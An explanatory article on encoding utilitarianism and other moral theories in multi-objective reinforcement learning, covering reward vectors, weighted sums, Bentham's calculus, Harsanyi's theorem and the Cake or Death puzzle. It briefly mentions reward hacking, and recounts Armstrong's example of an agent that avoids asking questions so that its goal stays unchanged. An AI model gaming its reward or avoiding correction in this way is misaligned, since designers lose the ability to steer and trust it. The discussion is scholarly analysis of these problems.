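# Utilitarianism and other moral theories in multi-objective reinforcement learning

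## Rewards, multiple objectives and moral theories

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives a number, called a reward, after each action. Over many attempts, it learns to favour the actions that bring the largest total reward. Multi-objective reinforcement learning gives the agent several rewards at each step instead of one. A self-driving car, for example, might receive separate scores for speed, cost and comfort.

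Since about 2016, researchers have also used these methods to write moral theories in a form that a program can optimise. Utilitarianism was the obvious candidate because utilitarians hold that people should bring about the greatest total welfare, and a reinforcement learning agent already seeks the greatest total reward. In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning*, a review of the field from an ethical standpoint, Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon (2024) argue that maximising future reward fits naturally with several branches of consequentialism, the wider family to which utilitarianism belongs. It is unclear whether the resemblance goes much beyond shared vocabulary. Duties and virtues have less obvious mathematical counterparts.

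### The Markov decision process

The standard model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process. Its main parts are:

- a set of states, each describing the environment at one moment (the car's position and speed, the road ahead);
- a set of actions (brake, accelerate, steer);
- a transition function, which gives the probability of each possible next state once the agent has taken an action in the present one;
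- a reward function, which gives the number that the agent receives for that step;
- a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

"Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. If something in the past affects what happens next, the designer has to include it in the state.

A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. It may be deterministic, or it may assign a probability to each action. One complete run is an episode, and the return is the discounted sum of its rewards: G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives ten steps late adds only about 3.5 to the return. The same policy can, by chance, produce different returns in different episodes. The value of a policy is its expected return, and the agent's task is to find a policy with the highest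 possible value.

The agent usually starts without knowing the transition function. *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) describes how it can still learn with a common algorithm called Q-learning. The agent keeps a table with one entry for every pair of state and action. Each entry estimates the return that will follow if the agent takes that action in that state and then acts as well as possible. The agent mostly picks the action with the highest entry, sometimes picks at random to explore, and updates the entries as it receives rewards. When there are too many states for a table, a neural network estimates the returns instead. The procedure is the same whether the reward measures profit, points in a game or pain avoided.

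### Reward vectors, weighted sums and the Pareto front

A multi-objective Markov decision process differs from a single-objective one only in its reward function. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) defines this function as returning a vector, a list of two or more numbers with one for each objective. The value of a policy is then also a vector, so the mathematics alone can no longer always rank two policies. For example, it does not rank them if one is better on speed and worse on comfort.

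A scalarisation function restores a ranking by turning the vector into one number. The simplest is the weighted sum. The designer gives each objective a positive weight so that the weights add up to 1, then multiplies each component by its weight and adds the results.

Deschamps and colleagues give the example of a car approaching a speed bump. The car can brake or accelerate. Its passenger is short of money, in no hurry and has back pain, so the passenger gives speed a weight of 0.1, saving money 0.5 and comfort 0.4.

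| Objective | Weight | Reward for braking | Weighted | Reward for accelerating | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.1 | −0.4 | −0.04 | 5 | 0.50 |
| Cost saving | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 | −0.2 | −0.10 |
| Comfort | 0.4 | 2.1 | 0.84 | −1 | −0.40 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 1.00 | | 0.00 |

Braking scores 1 and accelerating scores 0. Suppose the passenger is late for a train and puts more weight on speed, keeping the ratio between the weights on cost and comfort the same. Once the weight on speed passes about 0.24, accelerating scores higher, even though the car, the bump and the passenger's back are unchanged.

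The table covers a single step, but the same arithmetic works for a whole journey, because weighting each step's rewards and then adding them gives the same total as adding them first and then weighting the sums. A designer who knows the weights can therefore compute the weighted reward at every step and run any single-objective algorithm on it.

Some policies can be compared without weights. One policy Pareto-dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and strictly better on at least one. If the car could also swerve, for rewards of −0.5, 0.3 and 1, braking would be better on all three objectives, so no positive weights would favour swerving. Neither braking nor accelerating dominates the other, because accelerating is faster but braking is cheaper and more comfortable. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates. Some algorithms compute or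 approximate the whole front, and a person then chooses a policy from it. Thakar, Dixit and Tumer (2026), in *Post Hoc Extraction of Pareto Fronts for Continuous Control*, give the example of a legged robot that has to trade forward speed against a stable gait and energy use.

In practice, most designers still use a weighted sum. Thakar and colleagues call it the typical method and point out that each training run yields only one fixed trade-off. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses only weighted sums, which are common in the field but cannot express every preference a person might have.

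### Three families of moral theory

Moral philosophers usually sort theories of right and wrong into three families, which agree about what to do in easy cases but differ about why. Hursthouse and Pettigrove (2003), in their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Virtue ethics*, give the example of someone who plainly needs help. A utilitarian will point to the well-being that helping produces, a deontologist to a moral rule such as "Do unto others as you would be done by", and a virtue ethicist to the charity or benevolence of the act. A reward for helping would look the same under all three theories, so an agent's good behaviour in easy cases is weak evidence about which theory its designers have captured.

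The moral theories disagree in harder cases. In one well-known example, a runaway trolley is heading for five workers trapped on the track, and the only way to stop it is to push a large man into its path, which will kill him.

According to act utilitarianism, as defined in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism*, an act is right if and only if it produces a greater balance of good over bad, counting everyone, than any other act available to the agent at the time. If each death is an equal loss and nothing else is at stake, the act utilitarian must push, because pushing results in one death and standing by results in five. The slogan "the greatest happiness for the greatest number" describes the theory poorly, because an act that gives five people one unit of welfare each and takes ten units from a sixth makes most people happier but lowers total welfare by five units.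 *Consequentialism* separates classic utilitarianism into eleven claims, including that only pleasure and pain have value, that total rather than average welfare matters, and that everyone's benefit counts equally. Most pairs of these claims are logically independent, so a philosopher can accept some and reject others, and a programmer implementing utilitarianism has to decide which to include.

Deontologists judge choices by duties and prohibitions as well as, or instead of, their results. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), the most familiar versions of deontology hold that some choices are wrong however good their consequences, even when one wrongful act would prevent several others of the same kind. Deontologists who hold this view refuse to push the man, but many would permit a bystander to turn the trolley onto a side track where it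 will kill one worker, although the number of deaths is the same in both cases. Philosophers have long argued over what explains the difference. Kleingeld (2020), in *A Kantian Solution to the Trolley Problem*, looks for the answer in Kant's ban on using a person merely as a means.

Virtue ethicists start from character. On an influential account, the right act is the one a virtuous person would characteristically do, with an exception for tragic dilemmas. Applying this to the man beside the track requires working out what justice, courage and compassion would lead such a person to do. A virtue is also more than a habit of acting. An honest person has honest reasons and is distressed when friends are dishonest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* calls it reckless to credit anyone with a virtue from one observed action, or even a series of similar ones, which is an obstacle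 for a training method that scores actions.

### Machine ethics and its three routes

Machine ethics is the study of how autonomous systems can behave ethically. Its methods are top-down, bottom-up or hybrid, a division that Deschamps and colleagues trace to a 2005 article by Allen, Smit and Wallach. Tennant and colleagues prefer to treat the three groups as regions of a continuum.

In the top-down approach, programmers write rules in advance, often in formal logic. Regulators can read these rules and check whether a machine has followed them. But nobody has managed to define a word like "harm" for every situation a robot might meet, and rules can conflict. Tennant and colleagues recall an Isaac Asimov story in which a robot stays where it is, leaving its human colleagues in danger, because any move would break one of its laws. They add that experimenters have since reported similar deadlocks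 in real "ethical" robots.

In the bottom-up approach, the agent learns without being given a moral principle at the start. In inverse reinforcement learning, the agent watches people act and infers the reward function that would explain their behaviour. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method used to train large language models, people rank a model's outputs and the rankings become the training signal. Both methods can pick up preferences that nobody could have written down, but neither is guaranteed to work. The agent may need an enormous amount of experience, and it may engage in "reward hacking", which means collecting a high reward in a way its designers did not intend.

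Hybrid methods combine a stated principle with learning. In one design, a supervising program removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses. In another, designers write a moral theory into the reward function, and the agent learns by experience which actions score well. Most efforts to put utilitarianism into reinforcement learning take this second form. Combining a principle with learning avoids some of the rigidity of fixed rules, but the results depend heavily on how the principle is worded, since the agent will optimise a badly written one just as it would a good one.

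*Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) reviewed papers published before January 2024 and classed 12 as deontological, 11 as consequentialist and 4 as based on virtue ethics. Another 13 drew on the values of human experts. The consequentialist count is uncertain because most papers did not state their moral theory, and the reviewers classed those that mentioned no explicit rules or norms as consequentialist by default. They attributed the small number of virtue ethics papers to the difficulty of turning virtues into code.

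### The case for a vector of rewards

In *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem*, Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues (2018) made an early and influential argument for using several rewards in ethics. They found that the ethical, legal and safety-based frameworks proposed for keeping AI beneficial all require a decision-maker to consider several factors that may conflict. They accepted that each framework could be written as a utility function, but objected to the usual next step, maximum expected utility, in which the agent reduces everything to one number and picks the action with the highest average. They proposed instead keeping utility as a vector and choosing actions by a non-linear rule.

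*Multi-Objective Decision Making for Trustworthy AI* (Mannion, Heintz and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of such a rule, in which the agent first keeps the probability of a harmful event below an acceptable threshold and only then pursues the other objectives. The paper also shows the problems with combining all objectives into a single reward. A designer has no principled way to choose whether the penalty for an autonomous car hitting a piece of street furniture should be −10, −100 or −1,000,000. Once that penalty is added to the other rewards, it is also hard to tell which part of the total produced which behaviour.

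Hayes and colleagues make a similar point about explanation. If a robot with a single reward is asked why it smashed a vase, it can report only that swerving would have lowered its value by 3.451. A robot with separate objectives could report that swerving would almost certainly have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the family dog by half a percentage point. A person can then disagree with the estimate or with the importance given to the dog. Hayes and colleagues also object on political grounds that an engineer who tunes a single reward until the behaviour looks acceptable is making trade-offs that somebody else should make, such as the government responsible for a reservoir that supplies farmers and can flood towns. Many people may also find it unacceptable to combine moral and economic considerations in a single sum.

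Silver and colleagues proposed that maximising a single numerical reward is enough to produce intelligence and its associated abilities. Vamplew and several co-authors replied in 2022 that weighing conflicting objectives is a critical part of intelligence and will not necessarily arise from maximising one number. In *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) presented the method as a tool for pluralistic alignment, the task of fitting AI systems to people whose values differ.

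The 2018 argument makes a stronger case that vector rewards make moral choices open to scrutiny than that they change how an agent behaves. Someone still has to make the moral decision of choosing the scalarisation function. If they choose a weighted sum with fixed weights, the best policy is the same one a single-reward agent would learn from that sum, although the weights are visible, so other people can question and change them. Only rules other than the weighted sum can expand what the agent can be made to do.

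### Kinds of evidence

Vishwanath and colleagues also sorted their papers by type of contribution. They counted 28 with experiments, 25 with theoretical argument and 6 with mathematical proofs, and some papers fell under more than one heading. The evidence on moral theories in reinforcement learning divides more finely than that, and each kind can establish something different:

- Formal definitions fix exactly what an agent will maximise. Whether that quantity deserves the name of the moral theory is a separate matter.
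- Theorems about scalarisation functions hold for every agent that meets their assumptions, so they can rule out a whole class of designs.
- Proofs about designed environments can guarantee that an agent following an optimal policy behaves ethically, given the designers' own account of what is ethical.
- Simulations show what particular agents learned to do in a particular small world, often one built to bring out a single conflict.
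- Benchmarks let researchers compare agents on the same tasks, by whichever measure of ethical behaviour the benchmark's makers adopted.
- Surveys and recorded judgments reveal what people approve of, and can supply weights. They cannot settle whether those people are right.
- Philosophical arguments test whether a formula is faithful to the theory it is named after, and whether a machine that follows it is a moral agent at all.

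## Formal definitions: utilitarianism written as a reward function

### Bentham's calculus and the program Jeremy

Utilitarians described moral choice as a calculation long before anyone could program one. In 1789 the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham published *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, which lists seven circumstances that fix the value of a pleasure or pain:

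- intensity;
- duration;
- certainty or uncertainty;
- propinquity or remoteness, meaning how soon it will come;
- fecundity, the chance that more feelings of the same kind will follow;
- purity, the chance that feelings of the opposite kind will not follow;
- extent, the number of people it affects.

Bentham judged an act by totalling the pleasures and pains it would bring each person affected, then adding up the results.

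Most of this list corresponds to parts of a Markov decision process. The size of a reward can represent intensity, and the number of steps over which a pleasure keeps giving rewards can represent duration. The transition probabilities represent certainty, and the discount factor represents propinquity. Fecundity and purity need no separate term because the return already includes later feelings. Only extent is missing, since a standard reward function does not refer to people, so the designer has to write the sum over people into it.

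In 2005 two computer scientists and an ethicist implemented part of Bentham's calculus in a program called Jeremy. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes the program in detail. The user enters each possible action and the people it would affect, then estimates how pleasant or unpleasant the result would be for each person and how likely that is. Jeremy scores pleasure as 2, 1, 0, −1 or −2 and likelihood as 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. For each action, it multiplies the two numbers for each person and adds the products, then displays the action with the highest total. A fuller version of the algorithm also multiplies by how long the feeling lasts.

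Suppose the user is considering a party. The user has a middling likelihood of finding it very pleasurable (2 × 0.5 = 1), and a neighbour is very likely to find it somewhat unpleasant (−1 × 0.8 = −0.8), so the party scores 0.2. A quiet dinner has a middling likelihood of being somewhat pleasurable for the user (1 × 0.5 = 0.5) and would not affect the neighbour. Jeremy recommends the dinner because its score of 0.5 is higher.

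Anderson and colleagues thought that an ideal version of such a program might follow the theory better than people do, since it would calculate exactly, favour nobody and consider every option. They also proposed testing an ethical theory for consistency, completeness, practicality, and agreement with the intuitions of expert ethicists. They thought that hedonistic act utilitarianism, which counts only pleasure and displeasure, can pass the first three tests. They wrote that most ethicists believe it fails the fourth, because it can permit killing one unimportant person to save five important ones.

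Jeremy is a fair example of what a formal definition can establish by itself. Its developers showed that they could state a moral theory without contradiction and precisely enough for a computer to return an answer. This does not show that the answers are right, and the developers themselves moved on to a theory with several duties.

### From single acts to policies

Jeremy scores one decision at a time and relies on its user to predict the results. *Towards the Ethical Robot*, which Gips wrote for a 1991 workshop, had already listed what a robot would need to make such decisions on its own: a description of the situation and ways to generate possible actions, predict where each one leads, and evaluate the resulting situation. These correspond to the states, actions, transition function and reward function of a Markov decision process. Gips located the ethics in the evaluation. A reinforcement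 learning agent can learn to make the predictions from experience.

To make the agent utilitarian, the designer sets the reward at each step to the sum of the welfare changes of everyone affected. If there are n such people, and Δw₁ is the welfare that person 1 gains or loses during the step, then

r = Δw₁ + Δw₂ + … + Δwₙ

As before, the agent looks for the policy π with the highest expected return. The subscripts now count steps instead of people, and E marks the expected value:

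J(π) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

*Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2025) gives the same objective for reinforcement learning in general, so only how r is defined makes it utilitarian. Because the order of addition does not matter, J(π) is also the sum of each person's expected discounted welfare.

A programmer can misread "welfare change" in the formula. Suppose a person's welfare level falls from 0 to −5 at step 1 and returns to 0 at step 10. If the reward is the difference between successive levels, the person contributes −5 and later +5. Without discounting these cancel out, so the nine steps of suffering don't affect the total. If the reward is instead the pleasure or pain felt during each step, the person contributes −5 nine times, or −45. The formula needs the second version because only that version accounts for Bentham's criterion of duration.

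An act is right under this scheme if it belongs to an optimal policy, even when its immediate reward is negative, as with a painful vaccination. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, describe such an act as locally bad but globally good.

Although a policy is a kind of rule, an optimal policy under this formula follows the act utilitarian's approach, because it selects the best available act in each state and takes everyone else's behaviour as given. *Automating Moral Reasoning* (Slavkovik, 2022) defines rule utilitarianism as holding that the right act falls under a rule which, if generally followed, would produce the best balance of good over evil. A rule utilitarian designer would therefore have to score each policy by what would happen if everybody adopted it.

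*Q-learning as a model of utilitarianism in a human-machine team* (Krening, 2023) links utilitarianism to one algorithm, Q-learning. The parallel is close if the rewards are sums of welfare, because each entry in the Q-learning table then estimates the total welfare that will follow from one act. Picking the highest entry is then Jeremy's procedure, except that the numbers are learned instead of guessed by a user. If the reward is a team's speed or profit, the table doesn't estimate anyone's welfare. The claim in *Expected Utilitarianism* (2020) that reinforcement learning itself commits its users to a form of utilitarianism therefore needs a further argument.

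### What the designer still has to choose

Two programmers could implement this formula and get agents that behave very differently, because a person has to define several of its terms.

A utilitarian reward function must specify whose welfare counts. Gips asks about strangers, people in terminal comas, fetuses, whales and robots. He writes the general form as a weighted sum, Σ wᵢpᵢ, where pᵢ is the good that befalls person i and wᵢ is that person's weight. Leaving someone out is the same as giving them a weight of zero, so the agent will accept any harm to them for the slightest gain to someone who is included. Equal weights give classic utilitarianism. An egoist gives himself a weight of 1 and everyone else 0, while an altruist gives himself 0 and others positive weights. Some people object that maximising the total can be unjust to an unlucky few. A designer can address this by giving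 more weight to people who are badly off, though the result is no longer classic utilitarianism.

The designer also has to decide what the numbers measure. Bentham counted pleasure and pain, while other consequentialists have preferred happiness or a broader idea of well-being. Whatever the choice, Gips saw "a tremendous problem of measurement", since the amounts have to be comparable between people and suitable for adding. If one action gives Ann 4 units and another gives Ben 3, the agent helps Ann. If the designer had measured Ben's welfare in units half the size, Ben's gain would be 6 and the agent would help him instead. Ben's ranking of outcomes is the same on either scale, so the designer cannot use it to tell which scale is right.

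Whether to maximise total or average welfare matters only when the agent's actions affect how many people there are. With a fixed population, the average is the total divided by a constant, so both rank policies the same way. But if ten people have 5 units of welfare each, a policy that adds ten more people with 2 units each raises the total from 50 to 70 and lowers the average from 5 to 3.5, so only an agent that maximises the total would choose it.

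An agent that maximises expected welfare will accept a risk of harm for a slightly better average. Suppose one action is certain to produce 10 units of welfare, and another has an even chance of producing 30 or losing 9. The gamble averages 10.5, so the agent takes it, even if the possible loss would fall entirely on one person. A designer who finds this reckless can limit the probability of serious harm, as in the threshold rule that Mannion and colleagues described, but the agent is then no longer simply maximising expected total welfare. Act utilitarians who judge acts by their actual results would say that the agent acted wrongly whenever the gamble lost, however good the odds had been.

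The discount factor looks like a technical setting, and designers often choose it for technical reasons, such as keeping an endless sum finite. It can still reverse a moral decision. Suppose the agent can give one person 5 units now, or give three people 3 units each ten steps later:

| Discount factor | One person now | Three people, ten steps later | The agent helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discounting) | 5 | 9 | the three |
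| 0.99 | 5 | about 8.1 | the three |
| 0.9 | 5 | about 3.1 | the one |

The figure of 3.1 is 9 multiplied by 0.9¹⁰ (about 0.35). The tipping point for a ten-step delay is a discount factor of about 0.943. With a discount factor of 0.9, a delay of six steps is enough for the three people to lose.

Bentham included propinquity in his list, so discounting has some precedent in utilitarianism. But it is hard to reconcile with the principle that everyone's benefit counts equally, since the three people lose only because of when their benefit arrives. Discounting is easier to defend if the future is uncertain. If each step carries a 10% chance that the episode will end and later benefits never arrive, a factor of 0.9 gives the expected total. A designer who has already put that chance into the transition function would count it twice by also discounting. Another option is to add up undiscounted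 rewards to a fixed final step, but this ignores everything after that step.

### Three readings of the reward vector

So far the designer has added everyone's welfare together before the agent receives it. Multi-objective reinforcement learning can keep the numbers separate in a vector, but researchers use the vector's components for different things, and the meaning of "utilitarian" changes with the use. The vector (4, 1) might mean that Ann gains four units and Ben gains one, that an action does a lot for comfort and a little for safety, or that one moral theory rates the action higher than another does.

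| One component for each | "Utilitarian" means that | The weights express |
|---|---|---|
| person | the designer adds the components with equal weights | how much each person counts |
| value or kind of harm | the weights convert every component into welfare | how much welfare one unit of each is worth |
| moral theory | one component is the utilitarian's score | how likely each theory is to be correct |

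When the reward vector has one component per person, utilitarianism is a scalarisation function that adds the components. Suppose one policy gives two people returns of 9 and 1, and another gives them 4 each. The utilitarian sum ranks the first policy higher, by 10 to 8. Ghasemi and Crowley mention a max–min rule as an alternative, which ranks policies by the return of the worst-off person and so places the second policy higher, by 4 to 1. Using one component per person is the reading of utilitarianism closest to Bentham. Two-player simulations use this reading when they reward an agent with the sum of both payoffs. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi has the same setting and gives conditions under which a social ranking must be a weighted sum.

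Many designers instead use a separate reward component for each value, such as safety, fairness or honesty. Knoks and Slavkovik argue on philosophical grounds that separate rewards can represent separate moral reasons, whereas a single reward measuring how good an action is allows actions to be good in only one respect. A person choosing between a cigarette and a run, for example, has several things to consider, since smoking brings immediate pleasure but damages health, while running is uncomfortable but improves it.

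Whether such an agent is utilitarian depends on which values its reward components represent. Relief from pain and protection from injury can both count as welfare, and the weights then set how much of one makes up for a loss of the other. But a utilitarian values keeping promises only for the good it does, so a designer who rewards promise-keeping for its own sake has added a non-utilitarian duty.

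A weighted sum may also be the wrong way to combine duties. After building Jeremy, Anderson and colleagues built MedEthEx, a program that advises a health worker whose patient has refused treatment. It rates how well each option avoids harm, does good and respects the patient's autonomy. The team found linear weights too crude to capture how these duties relate, so they had the program learn a logical rule from cases on which ethicists agreed. Four training cases were enough for the rule to cover all 18 possible cases.

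In the remaining reading, each component is an action's score under a whole moral theory. Utilitarianism is then one theory among several, and the agent as a whole need not be utilitarian. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, point out that when all the theories' scores share a scale, the designer can weight each theory's score by its credence, the degree of belief that the theory is correct, and add the results. Often no such scale exists. If a utilitarian counts lives and a deontologist counts broken promises, multiplying one set of scores by ten can change what the agent does, even though the moral judgments behind the scores are the same.

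### A hidden utility function: Cake or Death

A designer may also be unsure which utility function, or scoring of outcomes, is right. *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making* (Abel, MacGlashan and Littman, 2016) models this uncertainty with a partially observable Markov decision process, in which part of the state is hidden. The hidden part includes the one true ethical utility function, so the agent is unsure which acts are good. The agent holds a belief, meaning a probability for each possible hidden state, and revises it as observations come in.

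Their simplest example is Cake or Death, a deliberately absurd problem from a 2015 paper by Stuart Armstrong. The agent believes there is a 50% chance that baking people cakes is ethical and a 50% chance that killing them is ethical. It can bake a cake for one person, kill three people, or ask a companion which is ethical, and the companion always answers correctly. Baking earns a reward of 1 if baking is ethical, killing earns 3 if killing is ethical, and everything else, including asking, earns 0.

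| Policy | If baking is ethical | If killing is ethical | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bake at once | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Kill at once | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Ask, then follow the answer | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The value of asking is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so the agent asks. It does so because the answer lets it choose the better act in both cases, not because anyone programmed it to be curious or cautious.

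Armstrong had used the puzzle to show how a similar agent could go wrong. That agent maximises an average of the candidate utility functions, weighted by how probable each one currently seems. When it learns something, the weights change, and so does its goal. It may avoid asking because the answer could lead it to do things that look bad by its present goal. In Abel and colleagues' model, the goal stays fixed and only the agent's estimate of it changes, so the agent cannot make its task easier by staying ignorant.

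The result depends on asking being quick and carrying little penalty. If asking takes one step and the agent discounts later rewards, asking is worth 2γ, which exceeds the value of killing immediately only when γ is above 0.75. If the agent cannot ask, it kills. It would do so whenever it assigned a probability above one in four to killing being ethical, because the reward for killing is three times as large.

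In Burning Room, Abel and colleagues' other example, a person sends a robot to fetch an object from a room that may be on fire. The short route may destroy the robot, and the long route may take so long that the object burns. The robot does not know whether its owner cares more about the object or the robot, and asking reduces its reward by 0.5. Abel and colleagues value the long route in a fire at 5.7 whatever the owner prefers, and the short route at 6.5 if the owner prefers the object and −11 if the owner prefers the robot. They conclude that the robot should ask first. But if the two preferences are equally likely, asking is worth 0.5 × 6.5 + 0.5 × 5.7 − 0.5 = 5.6 before any discounting, slightly less than taking the long route without asking. Asking is better only if the robot is already more than about 62% sure that the owner prefers the object.

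They see an advantage in weighing the downsides of finding something out, since an agent that does so would not perform horrible medical experiments on people to learn whether doing so is unethical. This is true only if the agent starts out believing that the experiments are probably very bad.

Knoks and Slavkovik credit the model with a separate moral reward function, which provides a standard for calling an act right or wrong. But they object that, in the state where killing earns 3, the model makes killing three people the morally best act. They compare the model's agent to one that is unsure whether it is rational to eat nutritious food or to commit suicide, asks, and does as it is told. They also argue that asking first is only one of the morally optimal policies, and that it is moral only incidentally. Abel and colleagues call the policy sensible because it maximises expected reward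 given the agent's beliefs, whereas a policy is moral if it maximises the true moral reward.

The complaint about killing has limited force because the rewards are placeholders, which Abel and colleagues never defend as a moral theory. The charge that good behaviour is incidental is harder to answer. Any agent, human or machine, that is unsure what is right can only act on its best estimate, so a gap between sensible and moral acts is unavoidable. But the gap can be wide. In the version of Cake or Death where the agent cannot ask, it correctly maximises expected reward by killing three people, even if baking is the ethical act.

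The model's hidden utility function need not be utilitarian. Abel and colleagues mention a utilitarian option in which the agent learns each person's preferences and maximises some combination of them, but leave open how to combine the preferences and who should teach the agent when its teachers disagree.

Once the problem is defined, the agent still has to find the best policy. Cake or Death has only three states, so a person can solve it by hand. For partially observable problems in general, Abel and colleagues cite a proof that no algorithm can always identify the best policy when there is no limit on how long the agent acts. With a limit, an algorithm exists but is intractable, so they propose looking for approximate methods that keep the agent's error within a known bound.

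## Theorems: what a weighted sum of objectives can and cannot express

### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

Utilitarians from Bentham onwards mostly took for granted that people's welfare should be combined by adding it up. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Harsanyi (1955) derived the sum from premises about choice under risk, without making addition a premise.

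The theorem is about lotteries, which give a probability to each possible outcome. A person obeys expected utility theory if there is a scale of numbers, called utilities, such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher average utility. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, set out three premises:

- Each person ranks lotteries by expected utility.
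- The social observer, meaning whoever judges what is better for society, also ranks lotteries by expected utility.
- The observer respects unanimity, a condition known as the Pareto principle. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the observer. If somebody prefers a lottery and nobody objects, the observer prefers it too.

It follows that the observer's utility W for any lottery p is a weighted sum of the individual utilities, with positive weights, plus a constant:

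W(p) = a₁U₁(p) + a₂U₂(p) + … + aₙUₙ(p) + b

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain why with very little mathematics. Suppose Ann's utilities run from 0 for her worst outcome to 1 for her best, and Ben's do the same. Write W(a, b) for the observer's utility when Ann is at a and Ben is at b, and set W(0, 0) to 0. Now compare two lotteries that depend on a coin toss:

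| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Together | Ann a, Ben b | Ann 0, Ben 0 |
| Apart | Ann a, Ben 0 | Ann 0, Ben b |

Ann has an even chance of a in both lotteries, and Ben has an even chance of b, so both are indifferent between the lotteries. By the Pareto principle, the observer is indifferent too. The observer's average utility must therefore be the same for both lotteries, which gives W(a, b) = W(a, 0) + W(0, b).

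We still have to work out each part. If Ann's utility for an outcome is 0.7, she is indifferent between having it for certain and having a 70% chance of her best outcome and a 30% chance of her worst. If Ben's utility is 0 in all three outcomes, the observer must be indifferent too, so W(0.7, 0) = 0.7 × W(1, 0). The same reasoning applies to Ben. Therefore W(a, b) = a × W(1, 0) + b × W(0, 1), where W(1, 0) and W(0, 1) are fixed weights.

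The sketch assumes that any outcome for Ann can occur alongside any outcome for Ben. Harsanyi relied on this assumption but did not state it until 1992, and other proofs do not need it. An egalitarian will object to how the premises rank the two lotteries in the table. If a and b are equal, Ann and Ben always end up equal in the "together" lottery and never in the "apart" lottery, yet the premises imply that the observer is indifferent between the two.

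### Why the weights need a common scale

The theorem does not determine the weights. An observer who gives Ann a weight of 0.99 and Ben 0.01 satisfies all three premises. To get closer to classic utilitarianism, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a principle of impartiality, under which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of welfare. The weights are then equal if everyone's utilities are on the same scale.

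This condition is demanding, and expected utility theory does not help to meet it. The theory does not fix the unit or zero point of each person's scale, so the measurement problem that Gips raised remains. We can infer from Ann's choices how much she values her own outcomes relative to each other, but not how their value to her compares with the value of Ben's outcomes to him.

Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, points out that utilitarianism and maximin need different comparisons between people. Utilitarians have to compare gains and losses, such as whether a spare concert ticket would do more for Ann or for Ben, but need not know who was better off to begin with. Maximin, which favours the worst-off person, requires comparing levels of utility but not gains. Suppose one policy gives Ann 10 and Ben 0, and another gives them 4 each. If a designer moves the zero point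 of Ben's scale so that all his numbers rise by 20, the totals go from 10 and 8 to 30 and 28, and the utilitarian ranking stays the same. The lowest numbers go from 0 and 4 to 10 and 4, so the maximin ranking reverses.

Harsanyi thought that people compare welfare between individuals all the time, by estimating how they would feel with someone else's circumstances and tastes. These estimates are often wrong, but that does not make them meaningless. The only exceptions he admitted were unusual cases, such as judging how much others enjoy an esoteric kind of abstract art. Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, defends a more definite unit, the smallest increase in happiness that a person can perceive. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that, with such units, a more sensitive person gains more welfare from the same rise in income.

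AI researchers also appeal to Harsanyi's theorem when they argue that a system serving many people should maximise a weighted sum of their utilities. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) disputes this, both as an ideal and as a guide to practice. It cites a proof that when developers pool comparisons from many people to train a language model, the result is equivalent to a Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its place in each voter's ranking. A Borda count reflects which of two answers a person prefers, but not how much the difference matters to them.

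Harsanyi's theorem also tacitly assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. In an example from Mongin and Pivato, Ann and Ben disagree about which of two events will happen. Ann gives the first event a probability of 0.6, and Ben gives it 0.4. A policy brings Ann 20 and Ben −10 if the first event happens, and the reverse if the second does. Each of them expects 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 10 = 8, so both prefer the policy to getting nothing, but only because each expects the other to lose. Mongin and Pivato call this "spurious unanimity". They show that when two people differ in both beliefs and utilities, Harsanyi's premises usually contradict each other. According to *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), an agent that serves people with different beliefs and respects the Pareto principle cannot keep its weights fixed. It shifts weight over time toward the person whose beliefs better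 predicted what it has observed. If everyone has the same beliefs, the weights stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

### Sen's objection: utility may not be welfare

The economist Amartya Sen accepted Harsanyi's mathematics but denied that the sum measured total welfare. The utilities come from choices between lotteries, so they reflect people's attitudes to risk as well as how well their lives go. Suppose each person's utility is the square root of their welfare. If two people each have 5 units of welfare, their total utility is about 4.5. If one has 10 units and the other has 0, their total utility is about 3.2. An observer who adds these utilities prefers the equal outcome, although total welfare is 10 in both. That observer satisfies all of Harsanyi's premises and is a prioritarian, who gives extra weight to gains for people who are badly off.

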